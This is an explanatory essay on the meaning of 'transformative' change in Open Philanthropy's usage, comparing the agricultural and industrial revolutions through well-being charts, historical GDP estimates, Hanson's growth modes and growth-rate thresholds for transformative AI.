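# Transformative Change: Comparing It with the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, and What to Call It

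## Where the definition came from and the two revolutions it refers to

Transformative change is change in human civilisation on the scale of the agricultural revolution, when people went from foraging to farming, or the industrial revolution, when they went from hand production to machines. This use of "transformative" is recent and comes from philanthropy. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained how Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, was thinking about AI. Karnofsky suggested that a funder considering any cause ask what the most significant developments in history were, and whether a development in that cause could compare. He expected the answer to be "no" for most causes, including most of those Open Philanthropy already worked on. Where the answer was "yes", he thought it would be a mistake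 to ignore the possibility.

The question makes more sense given how Open Philanthropy chose its grants. A month earlier, in *Hits-based giving* (2016), Karnofsky had compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. Open Philanthropy was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. Expected value is the total found by multiplying the good each possible outcome would do by its probability and adding the results. Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Their expected values are equal, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. If the second grant had the same chance of preventing 50,000 deaths, its expected value would be ten times that of the first. At an Open Philanthropy research event in 2017,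 Karnofsky imagined ten big bets, nine of which fail "miserably and even comically" while the tenth goes very well.

A funder that reasons this way depends heavily on its few largest outcomes, so it needs a way to sort causes by how large their outcomes could be. For US policy, Open Philanthropy had been thinking about changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky wanted a category for changes larger than that.

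The danger of a category defined by the size of the stakes is that even a tiny probability, multiplied by a big enough stake, gives a large product, so a funder could use it to justify almost any grant. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky had argued against it in the past, and he did not rest his case for AI on size alone. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and he wrote that this estimate mattered to how highly Open Philanthropy ranked the cause. The category covers only how much is at stake, so the probability has to be argued for separately.

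### Why the definition names an effect

Karnofsky first defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to ...". "Precipitates" means that the AI must cause the transition, not just coincide with it. The transition can be slightly smaller than those revolutions, and there is no upper limit on its size. The definition doesn't say how to compare transitions. Karnofsky conceded that it leaves a great deal of room for judgment, and he added a longer definition that mostly lists things AI systems might be able to do.

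Karnofsky could have used an existing term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Artificial general intelligence, on the definition Karnofsky took from Wikipedia, is a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Both terms describe abilities. *Transformative AI*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, contrasts them with transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on humanity through areas such as the economy, state power and international security.

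Karnofsky preferred to define transformative AI by its effects because a machine could change the world without matching people at everything. For example, a system that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, yet lack many ordinary human abilities. A funder watching only for superintelligence would miss such a system, along with its benefits and risks, which might differ from those of superintelligence. His forecast also depended on the broader category, since he thought there were many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which did not require replicating most of what a human brain does. The definition also let him set aside whether a machine could have consciousness or emotions, which has little bearing on how much it changes the world.

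A drawback of this choice is that nobody can measure a transition until it is well under way, whereas engineers can test what a machine does when they build it. The historical transitions also took a long time. In 1800, when the new machinery was already running in Britain, an observer there would have had little evidence that living standards across the world were about to rise above their old range.

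### The two revolutions

Karnofsky chose these two episodes because he believed both had brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". He also thought they gave some support to forecasts of a third. New technologies and ideas that people developed using their intelligence seem to have driven both. Two such transitions have also happened in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, so it is hard to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

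The agricultural revolution, also called the Neolithic Revolution, was the shift from foraging to farming. For most of the human past, people hunted, fished and gathered wild plants, usually in small groups that moved to follow their food. People in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East then began to sow cereals their ancestors had gathered, such as wheat and barley, and to herd animals they had hunted, such as sheep and goats. People in China, Mesoamerica and several other regions took up farming independently, with rice, millet or maize. A field feeds far more people than the same area of wild land, but people have to stay and tend it, so farmers settled in villages and stored grain. Their populations grew, and over the following millennia they developed towns, specialised crafts, states and writing. Dates vary with what a writer takes as the beginning. Karnofsky places the revolution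 within about the last 10,000 years, while Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), gives roughly 10,000 BCE, or some 12,000 years ago. The difference matters little because the process took thousands of years and reached different regions at different times.

The industrial revolution began in Britain, and Muehlhauser follows the usual dating of about 1760 to 1830. Before it, most of the world's people worked on the land, and craftsmen made goods with hand tools. Muscle, wood, wind and running water supplied nearly all the energy. A family might spin yarn at home, one thread at a time. By the end of the period, machines in British mills spun many threads at once, powered at first by water and increasingly by coal-burning steam engines. The first steam railways were also carrying goods and passengers. Industrialisation then spread to western Europe and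 North America and, much later, to most of the rest of the world.

When people use the industrial revolution as a measure of size, they include the lasting growth that followed the seventy years in Britain. Muehlhauser quotes the economist Robert Lucas, who describes population and production growing at similar, slow rates until about the start of the nineteenth century, after which production grew much faster. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, says real income per person in the most fortunate countries has risen ten- to fifteenfold over the last 200 years. Deirdre McCloskey, another economic historian, calls the revolution the most important event since the domestication of plants and animals, and perhaps since the invention of language. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the growth and the other changes that followed, but he considers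 that assumption "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". Historians still disagree about how sudden the break was.

Steam power, which drove pumps, mills, locomotives and ships, is what economists call a general purpose technology. Such a technology is widely used, has many different applications and has many spillover effects, meaning benefits to people and industries beyond those that developed or paid for it. Electricity is the standard example. It lights streets, runs motors and refrigerators, smelts aluminium and carries messages, and inventors used it to build radio and the computer. Some of its effects came from reorganising factories. Once each machine had its own motor, the owner could arrange the machines to suit the work instead of lining them up along a shaft from one central engine.

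Calling a technology "general purpose" describes how widely people use it and how much else they build on it, whereas "transformative", in Karnofsky's sense, describes the size of the change that follows. A single narrow invention might in principle bring about an enormous change, and a very versatile one might produce a moderate change in many places. It is hard to tell whether electricity was transformative by itself, because it spread when industrial growth was already under way and there is no clean way to separate its effect from everything else that was happening.

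### From transformative AI to transformative developments

The comparison with the two revolutions can apply to developments other than AI. Karnofsky ended his essay with a list of others he thought were strong candidates to be transformative in principle. It included a far better ability to understand and modify the human body and brain, extremely cheap and clean energy, radically improved manufacturing, and a social science good enough to change how people live. It also included pandemics, worst-case climate change, and dramatic shifts in geopolitics or cultural values.

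Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, called a change "transformative" if it was about as large as the one people often attribute to the industrial revolution, and he called anything that might cause such a change a "transformative development". His study grew out of an investigation for the organisation, but he published it as a personal project that did not represent its position. Of Karnofsky's two revolutions, he mainly used the industrial one, because the agricultural revolution predates written records and there is little data on how well people lived then. Changes for the worse could also qualify, such as a catastrophe that returned living conditions to their level before 1760, although he found no negative change that large in recorded history.

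The wider term caught on in at least one place, the wiki of the EA Forum. The forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The wiki's entry *Transformative development* was first about "transformative technology", but its editors later changed the heading and credited the idea to Muehlhauser. The change was sensible, since a pandemic or a shift in values is not a technology.

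To show how high his threshold was, Muehlhauser began with a very large change that he placed below it, the Green Revolution. In the middle of the twentieth century, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for research into better farming in poor countries, and the Green Revolution is the name given to the high-yielding crops and growing methods that resulted. Muehlhauser repeated its admirers' claims that it helped start the rapid growth of the "Asian Tigers", moved several countries from poor to middle income, turned India from a country in famine into a wheat exporter, and saved over a billion people from starvation.

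These claims are less well supported than their frequent repetition suggests. Muehlhauser was paraphrasing remarks Karnofsky made at an event, and he says that he does not discuss the evidence for them. Open Philanthropy's *Hits-based giving* had taken the figure of a billion from Wikipedia.

But the comparison does not depend on the figure being right. Muehlhauser ranks the Green Revolution below the changes he wants to call transformative even if every claim made for it is true, though he does not calculate the gap. A plausible reason for the ranking is that the Green Revolution helped poorer countries follow a path that industrial countries had already opened, whereas the industrial revolution changed what any country could expect. If that is right, a development can be among the best things philanthropy ever paid for and still not be transformative.

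### How the funder uses the term now

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and announced its new name in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The definition stayed almost the same after the change. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* defines "transformative" progress as progress that leads to changes in civilisation "at least as large as" those of the two revolutions. This is slightly stricter than Karnofsky's "comparable to", which would include a change somewhat smaller than either. The threshold also affects applicants. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient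 Giving excluded work that was not likely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks, saying it wanted proposals about impacts on the scale of "transformative AI".

The phrase "transformative AI" has since become a label for a programme and a period. *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026) identifies Rosenfeld as deputy director of a division with a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. In July 2026 the Technion, an Israeli university, circulated a Coefficient Giving call titled *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026). Its sample projects included help for emerging economies facing labour market disruption, and clinical trial systems for poorer countries. These are sensible preparations for a change of any size, and a reader new to the phrase would have no reason to connect it with the agricultural revolution.

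The same organisation also uses the word in its everyday sense. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* says that many grants have not delivered what staff hoped for, "including some we hoped would be transformative", and discusses disappointments such as gene-drive research against malaria. The staff are very unlikely to have expected each of those grants to rival the industrial revolution. Karnofsky also used the everyday sense in April 2016, when he wrote of "potentially transformative philanthropy" a month before he gave the word its special meaning.

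### Size, respect and word

Three matters are tangled together in all this, and it helps to take them apart.

Definitions of transformative change differ on how large the change must be. A change slightly smaller than the agricultural or industrial revolution could be "comparable to" it but not "at least as large as" it. Both wordings leave open how similar in size the two revolutions were.

Whether an event counts as transformative also depends on which of its effects one measures. The industrial revolution altered incomes, lifespans, energy use and the destructiveness of war. A future event might have as large an effect in one respect and little effect in others. For example, a lasting worldwide dictatorship could end political freedom while output kept growing as before. Two people might therefore agree on every forecast about such an event and still disagree about whether it was transformative,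 because one was thinking of income and the other of political freedom.

The last question is what to call it. Someone can accept the threshold and the measure but still think "transformative" is a poor choice of word, as Muehlhauser partly did. In a footnote, he called the terminology less than ideal, in part because most people use the word for much smaller changes, and he hoped somebody else might suggest a better term.

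## Measuring the change by human well-being and power

Muehlhauser kept the word "transformative" despite his doubts, and tried to clarify it by showing how large a change he meant. He collected the best figures he could find on how people lived before and after the industrial revolution and put them on one chart. This is a reasonable way to make up for an imperfect word, because most people have only a vague idea of how big the industrial revolution was, and a better word wouldn't change that. Open Philanthropy later reused his charts to correct people who had misread the term.

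He first listed the aspects of human well-being that seemed most fundamental to him. For each, he looked for a measure with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE and charted it to 2000. He then compared how much the measure varied before industrialisation with how much it changed afterwards. He counted the years up to 1760 as pre-industrial and the years after 1800 as post-industrial, because many of the measures turn upward between about 1800 and 1880, late in Britain's industrial revolution or soon after it.

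His list covered subjective well-being (how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives), physical health, economic well-being, social well-being (such as trust and good relationships), and "empowerment" (the ability to live the kind of life one wants). He split empowerment into energy, technology and political freedom. Researchers began measuring happiness and trust only recently, so he had to leave subjective and social well-being off the chart, but he found six measures for the rest.

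### The six measures

Life expectancy at birth is a proxy for physical health, since hunger, disease, violence and accidents all lower it. Historians seem to think the world average stayed between 25 and 30 years for most of recorded history, so Muehlhauser estimates that it varied by up to about 5 years before industrialisation. The highest average since then is about 36 years above the pre-industrial peak, a change more than seven times as large as the earlier variation.

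One of his two economic measures is gross domestic product (GDP) per person, the value of everything an economy produces in a year divided by its population. He took his figures from *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) by De Long, an economist at Berkeley. They are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries and over time. World GDP per person was about $90 to $200 from ancient times until 1800. It reached $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000.

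The other economic measure is the share of people in extreme poverty, defined here as living on less than a dollar a day after allowing for prices. Muehlhauser included it because an extra $500 does far more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone living on $50,000 a year. For nearly all of history, nearly everyone was extremely poor. Estimates begin in 1820, and the share has fallen since then.

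For energy, he used the historian Ian Morris's estimates of how much energy people took from their surroundings, in kilocalories per person per day. Morris counted food (including animal feed), fuel, and the raw materials for things like clothes and buildings. More energy makes almost any goal easier to reach. Building a house, for example, is easier with power tools and a connection to the grid. Energy capture per person rose very slowly until just after 1800 and then rose steeply.

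War-making capacity, also from Morris, is used as a proxy for technology in general. Muehlhauser reasoned that a society able to fly bombs to the other side of the world in hours can also fly people and goods there, and that one able to mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin too. Another reason for the choice is that historians know a lot about war in very different periods, because armies kept records and many peoples buried men with their weapons. Patents, by contrast, are no use for studying 400 BCE. Wars also test power directly, whereas a scientific advance may not increase power until it is applied. James Clerk Maxwell's equations greatly advanced the understanding of electricity, but they gave nobody much more power until people built things with them.

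Morris scored each society on factors including the number of its fighters, the range and force of their weapons, how fast it could move them and how well it could supply them. He gave the West in 2000 the maximum of 250 points, while no society before 1600 scores as high as 0.2. The increase is real, but it fits "power" better than "well-being". A society's score rises when it builds more powerful weapons, such as the bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, which was 70 to 80 times as powerful as everything the US Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in the Second World War.

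The chart measures political freedom as the share of the world's people living in a democracy, which was 0.69% in 1800 and later rose steeply. The chart shows zero for every earlier year because the dataset, Polity IV, starts in 1800, though Muehlhauser is confident that ratings for earlier centuries would also be close to zero.

He thought the share of people who are not enslaved might be a better measure of freedom, because slavery takes away many freedoms at once. He started to compile regional estimates but could not finish, and he kept changing his mind about the likely shape of the curve. In France and England, serfdom had largely replaced slavery by the late Middle Ages, which suggests that freedom began to spread long before industrialization. But serfs were not very free either, and slavery flourished in the Islamic world during the same centuries. Most abolition worldwide came after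 the British campaign of about 1800 to 1840. It is therefore unclear whether this measure turned upward when the others did.

### What the combined chart shows

On the combined chart, where each measure has its own vertical axis, all six lines run nearly flat for more than 2,500 years and then turn sharply soon after 1800. Muehlhauser then marked other famous events on the chart and found no comparable turn near any of them. He concluded that no other transition in recorded history was remotely similar in size. The agricultural revolution might be similar, but he left it out for lack of data.

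He also pointed out that health, income and freedom could have risen and fallen separately over the centuries, in which case the chart would have had no single turning point.

The six measures overlap, as Muehlhauser acknowledges, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measures would be. An economy that captures more energy generally produces more, and a country with a higher average income usually has fewer people in extreme poverty. Morris's energy and war-making scores both depend heavily on technology. But life expectancy and democracy are different enough from income that their agreement with it adds some evidence.

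### How much depends on the scale

A sceptic could say that much of the apparent change comes from the choice of scale for the vertical axis. On a linear scale, anything that grows by a steady percentage for long enough looks flat at first and then steep, even if nothing special happened at the apparent bend. A logarithmic scale avoids this problem because equal distances on it represent equal percentage changes. The size of the industrial change in GDP looks very different on the two scales.

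GDP per person ranged from 90 to 200 dollars before industrialisation, then rose from 200 to 6,539 dollars. On a linear scale, the later rise (6,339 dollars) is about 58 times the earlier range (110 dollars). On a logarithmic scale, it is only about 4.4 times as large, since the earlier range is ln(200/90) ≈ 0.80 and the later rise is ln(6,539/200) ≈ 3.49. The range before 1800 was slightly more than one doubling, and the rise afterwards was about five doublings.

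For income, the logarithmic comparison is probably fairer. An extra $100 a year could mean the difference between hunger and enough food for someone who lives on $100, but someone who lives on $6,400 would barely notice it. Muehlhauser himself relies on this point when he explains why extreme poverty matters. For life expectancy, the linear comparison makes more sense, since an extra year is just as long whether people usually die at 30 or at 65.

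The bend is still visible on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth would appear as a straight line. In De Long's series, income took five centuries to double from its low point in 1300, then doubled five times in the next two centuries. So the claim that industrialisation brought the largest change in recorded history still holds. But incomes also changed substantially before then. On the same estimates, GDP per person fell by a third between 1000 and 1300, which would have been miserable to live through but is invisible on the linear chart.

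### How De Long estimated early incomes

Nobody recorded GDP in 1000 BCE, so De Long had to infer it. He started from estimates by the economist Angus Maddison, which begin in 1820. From then until the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about $1,165 more world GDP per person. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier centuries and used it to estimate income from population growth.

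De Long's reasoning follows Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it has used up any gain in production. If people had had plenty to eat, their numbers would have grown quickly. Their numbers grew very slowly, so most of them must have lived close to subsistence. The American think tank Equitable Growth reprinted the paper with new passages as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), in which De Long jokes that the method lets economists "make data up out of thin air".

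The rises and falls in pre-industrial income on the chart are based on estimated population growth. Income and population growth may well have usually moved together, but a plague can slow population growth while leaving more land for each survivor, which can raise income. Another series in the same paper is based on the assumption that income was constant before 1500.

Skeletal evidence, which does not depend on population figures, gives some support to the general picture of long-lasting poverty, though it cannot confirm the figure for any particular century. According to Equitable Growth's reprint, men in pre-industrial farming societies stood about 63 inches tall on average, against 69 today, with no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age. People that short had probably eaten badly as children.

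De Long's treatment of the years after 1800 is a larger problem. Standard GDP estimates value past production at recent prices and don't account for the things people could not buy at all. De Long says he would be extremely unhappy with his current income if he could spend it only on goods from before 1800. He estimated that about three-quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth since then by four, a step he calls somewhat arbitrary.

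Muehlhauser charted the adjusted series. De Long also published a series without the adjustment for new goods, in which GDP per person ranges from 331 to 722 dollars between 1000 BCE and 1800 and reaches 6,103 in 2000. In that series, the later rise is about 14 times the earlier range on a linear scale and about 2.7 times on a logarithmic one. Leaving out new goods must understate the change, because they matter to people's lives. But the linear ratio falls from 58 to 14 when this one rough adjustment is removed, so it should not be quoted as a historical measurement.

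Some of the other lines are also less certain than they look. Muehlhauser drew pre-industrial life expectancy and extreme poverty as gently sloping lines to represent what historians say in general, so the lines leave out any fluctuations that nobody measured. However, life expectancy has risen so much that even sizable errors in the early estimates would not hide the increase. Every source he found puts it below 45 in every region of the ancient and medieval world, and the world average in 2000 was about 66.

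### What newer estimates change

Economic historians have done much work since he published his charts in 2017, but they have few independent sources for the whole period. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, identifies only two attempts to estimate long-run world growth that come close to best practice: De Long's and the Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work. De Long built on Maddison's figures, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

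The newer figures since 1820 agree well with the older ones. In a chapter on GDP for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Bolt and van Zanden put world GDP per person at $1,174 in 1820, $9,915 in 2000 and $14,700 in 2016, all at 2011 prices. It rose about 8.4-fold from 1820 to 2000, almost exactly as much as in De Long's series without the adjustment for new goods.

Their figures change the timing of the change more than its size. They average countries' growth rates, weighted by population, which comes closer to a typical person's experience than the growth of total output does. This average was only 0.02% a year between 1820 and 1850, a rate at which income would take over 3,000 years to double. It rose to 0.34% a year from 1850 to 1870, 0.74% from 1870 to 1900, and 3% in the 1950s. So for most people, the sharp turn "shortly after 1800" came two or more generations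 later.

They also find more growth before industrialisation than a flat world average would suggest. GDP per person around the North Sea tripled between 1347 and 1820, and world GDP per person rose nearly as much between 1820 and 1950. Growth after 1820 was therefore new partly in its speed and partly in its spread, since China, India and the Middle East had stagnated or declined while the North Sea countries grew. The University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project* (2024), which announced an update with pre-industrial estimates for 13 countries, describes pockets of growth before 1820 and a worldwide acceleration only after that date.

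All these early figures need caution. Bolt and van Zanden grade data from 1 (high quality) to 4 (low), and they give no region better than a 3 for 1820. The estimates also depend on the choice of prices. Projecting incomes backwards using relative prices from 2011 makes Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820, because oil was expensive in 2011. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2025) compares the biases of three ways of setting the prices. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) goes back to the year 1, but it joins the Maddison estimates to modern World Bank data, so it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

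GDP is only one of the six measures. *A composite view on inequality and well-being*, by the historian Auke Rijpma, combines ten indicators since 1820, including wages, height, life expectancy, education, democracy and working hours. The scores have no natural unit, so they are meaningful only when compared with each other. Britain's rose from −0.27 in 1820 to 0.09 in 1870 and 2.87 in 2000. India's fell from −0.59 in 1820 to −0.78 in 1870, and was −0.84 in 1910 and 0.77 in 2000. China's also fell between 1820 and 1870, and most of its gain came after 1950.

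Every region ended far better off than it began, which supports Muehlhauser's general picture. Rijpma also writes that no country in 2000 did worse than the United States in 1820, but his table puts Nigeria at 0.27 in 2000, below the United States at 0.31 in 1820. His statistical method gives more weight to indicators that rise and fall together, so it tends to give less weight to any part of life that changed differently from the rest. Biodiversity, for example, enters his index with a negative weight.

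In the newer work, then, the industrial change is still the largest in recorded history, but it is slower and much less even than a single worldwide trend line suggests. For a couple of generations, most of the world's people benefited little from living in the industrial era.

### Happiness, cores and causes

The most serious gap in the chart is happiness. Muehlhauser thinks it is hard to say whether a long-run happiness curve would look like the others. People who live in pre-industrial conditions today report much lower well-being than most people do, which suggests it would. But people adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps most people in the past had adapted to theirs. Psychologists have generally not shown that answers to happiness surveys mean the same thing in different cultures, let alone in different centuries.

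If adaptation is strong enough, the industrial revolution could have multiplied income many times over while making people only slightly happier. It would still be an enormous change in health and what people can do. But a reader who thinks only happiness ultimately matters could reasonably doubt that the chart measures well-being at all.

Morris's two series cover only the "cores" of Western and Eastern civilisation, the most developed regions at each date, which moved over time. Muehlhauser guesses that a worldwide energy curve would rise less steeply, since people outside the cores presumably used less energy.

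The chart cannot show that the industrial revolution caused what followed. Most of the turns came decades after 1830, and he suggests that industry took time to spread abroad and that its benefits took time to reach ordinary people. The cause hardly matters for measuring the size of the change. It matters much more to a funder who wants to judge which future developments could produce another such change, because that depends on knowing what caused the last one.

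### Change for the worse

A catastrophe would be transformative in Muehlhauser's sense only if it amounted to a "reverse industrial revolution" within a century or two. A nearby supernova that killed everyone would qualify. To gauge how much smaller a catastrophe might still qualify, he estimated the death tolls of the worst events in recorded history that lasted three decades or less. These are the eight largest, with the First World War added because he uses it later.

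| Event | Years (CE) | Share of world population killed |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | about 9.7% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | about 9.5% |
| An Lushan Rebellion | 755–763 | about 5.6% |
| Xin Dynasty | 9–24 | about 5.3% |
| Fall of the Ming Dynasty | 1635–1662 | about 4.6% |
| 1918 flu pandemic | 1918–1919 | about 3.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | about 2.9% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–544 | about 2.7% |
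| First World War | 1914–1918 | about 0.8% |

None of these events seems to have changed the course of any of the six lines for long. They did not even have a lasting effect on world population. The Second World War, which killed more people than any other event on the list, shows up as a small kink in the population curve, which then keeps rising.

One objection is that a catastrophe might have prevented an improvement that was about to happen, leaving the lines flat and the loss invisible. Muehlhauser accepts this possibility but doubts it. Historians seem to agree that the industrial revolution needed several conditions at once. The ancient Greeks and Romans had Archimedes, a working steam engine and a geared machine for calculating the movements of the sun and moon, but they did not industrialise. A disaster could have blocked an industrial revolution only if everything else it needed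 was already in place.

He then had to decide how many deaths would make him start to worry seriously. He thought the medieval disasters might be a poor guide because they struck a world that was hardly growing, and knocking a fast-growing civilisation off its path may be easier than getting a stagnant one to start growing. So he looked at the worst case since industrialisation, the First World War and the flu pandemic that followed it. Together they killed about 4.1% of the world's people and did not come close to reversing the trend. He multiplied that figure by four to get 16.4%, then rounded it to 15%, or about 1.1 billion people when he was writing.

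He describes the figure as somewhat arbitrary, and the evidence gives no particular reason to choose a factor of four. The death tolls are also very uncertain. For the Black Death, he took the geometric mean of low and high estimates of about 21 million and 68 million deaths. On the high estimate, the plague killed roughly 17.5% of the world's people, which is over his threshold, yet civilisation recovered. He would presumably answer that a medieval recovery is weak evidence about a modern one.

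A death toll is also an unreliable guide to lasting damage. Muehlhauser notes that a worldwide authoritarian government could change the trajectory of human well-being without killing a billion people. The 15% is best understood as the point beyond which we can no longer look to history for reassurance. He quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who compares humanity to a sapling tended by someone with little experience of saplings. Even if the sapling would survive losing 40% of its branches, that person could not be confident that its long-term growth would be unaffected.

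### A cure for cancer

A universal cure for cancer shows how high the bar is for beneficial change. It would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, according to the estimate Muehlhauser uses, because most of the people it saved would later die of something else. Elsewhere the average gain would be smaller, since more people die of other causes before they are old enough to get cancer. He expects the economic benefit to be roughly comparable and the effect on the other measures to be smaller, perhaps negligible.

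The American gain of 2.83 years is about a thirteenth of the 36-year gain that followed industrialisation. Muehlhauser agrees that a cure for cancer would be a huge benefit but would not call it transformative, although most people readily would. The 2.83 years are also more than half of the total variation he allows for in world life expectancy between 1000 BCE and 1760.

He compares a cure for cancer with AI that could automate most human labour and with preventing a large-scale nuclear war. He thinks either would very probably have vastly greater effects than the cure, though he admits that nobody has precise estimates of them. His estimate for cancer is based on mortality data, but the rest of the comparison is based on judgment. That judgment is easier to accept for nuclear war, since a war that killed a large part of humanity would plainly lower life expectancy by more than a few years.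 For AI, it depends on how automation would affect people's health, incomes and freedom, which the historical charts cannot show.

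## Measuring the change by economic growth

A growth rate is easier to check than a combined judgment about health, income and freedom. Statistical agencies estimate output every year, so forecasters can say how likely the economy is to reach a given rate by a given date, and anyone can later look up whether it did. Several writers have therefore expressed the comparison with the two revolutions as a growth rate.

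Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^t. Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for t gives:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. Over forty years, compounding would make the economy about 3.3 times as large at 3% growth and about 36,000 times as large at 30%.

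### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described both revolutions in terms of doubling times. He revised the paper until December 2000, and the figures here come from the May 2000 version. His series contains 54 estimates of world output across two million years, and Open Philanthropy credits him as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period. He took most of the estimates from De Long, but for the time before 10,000 BCE he substituted newer population estimates, based largely on genetic evidence.

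Hanson proposed that the world economy usually grows at one steady rate, which he called a growth mode. Many activities grow faster than the whole economy for a while, then slow because the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one keeps growing that fast until it makes up most of the economy, and overall growth then speeds up to match.

The simplest way to model this is to add several exponential curves together, each with its own starting size and doubling time. Suppose an old economy of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years, and a new one of a single unit doubles every 15 years. After 90 years, the new economy has 64 units, about 6% of the total, and overall growth is about 0.3% a year. After another 90 years, it has 4,096 units, nearly four-fifths of the total, and overall growth is about 3.7% a year. The new economy has grown at the same rate throughout, but someone who saw only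 the total would think a revolution had happened.

Hanson needed four such curves to fit the data well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period of history. It seemed to be there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a plain sum to describe. He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

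When a is 1, the formula gives the plain sum. A larger value makes the changeover sharper, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. Three modes fitted the data slightly better with this formula than four had before.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Became the largest mode | Doubling time, flexible formula | Became the largest mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
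| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| (no clear match) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Under the flexible formula, the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. The two revolutions appear as jumps because nothing else in the series changed the growth rate nearly as much. Hanson acknowledged that this is a strong claim. It implies that of the thousands of large changes in economic history, only a handful were fundamental, and the rest either mattered little or would have happened at about that time anyway.

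The value of *a* also indicates how each revolution happened. For the change from hunting to farming it is 2.4, which means a sharp break, and Hanson suggests this is because the two ways of life competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry it is 0.094. He thinks farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farms with better technology.

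Hanson then estimated that if the next mode were faster than industry by the same proportion as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow several million-fold in a year. The abstract of Hanson's final version describes the doubling time as "days, not years", and says the evidence only weakly suggests this. That evidence is two changes of growth mode, plus a third comparison with the growth of animal brains before humans existed, which was not economic growth.

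He also tested his curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The plain sum then predicted 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, compared with 37-fold in his series. The flexible formula, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth and moved the arrival of the industrial mode from 2020 to 2060.

The preferred formula has done poorly since then too. At the changeover its growth rate is the average of the farming and industrial rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years in 2020. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), reports that output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. Part of this gap arises because Hanson's data include De Long's allowance for new goods. Spread evenly over two centuries, the allowance adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. Adding it to the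 recent growth rate shortens the doubling time to about 16 years, close to the 15 years given by the plain sum but still well above the 12.5 years given by the preferred formula.

### A tenfold acceleration

Hanson described history without defining transformative change. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a definition for AI in a 2020 draft report. She started from Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution and asked how much that revolution had raised growth. In her rough figures, world output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, so she counted AI as transformative if it could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, she explained that the term was meant for AI with an unprecedentedly large impact,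 whatever form it took, and that the tenfold acceleration made this more precise.

Her colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives her threshold as growth of roughly 20% to 30% a year. He set his own just above it, defining "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. His accompanying blog post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), describes this as ten times the average since 1900, which is roughly 3% a year.

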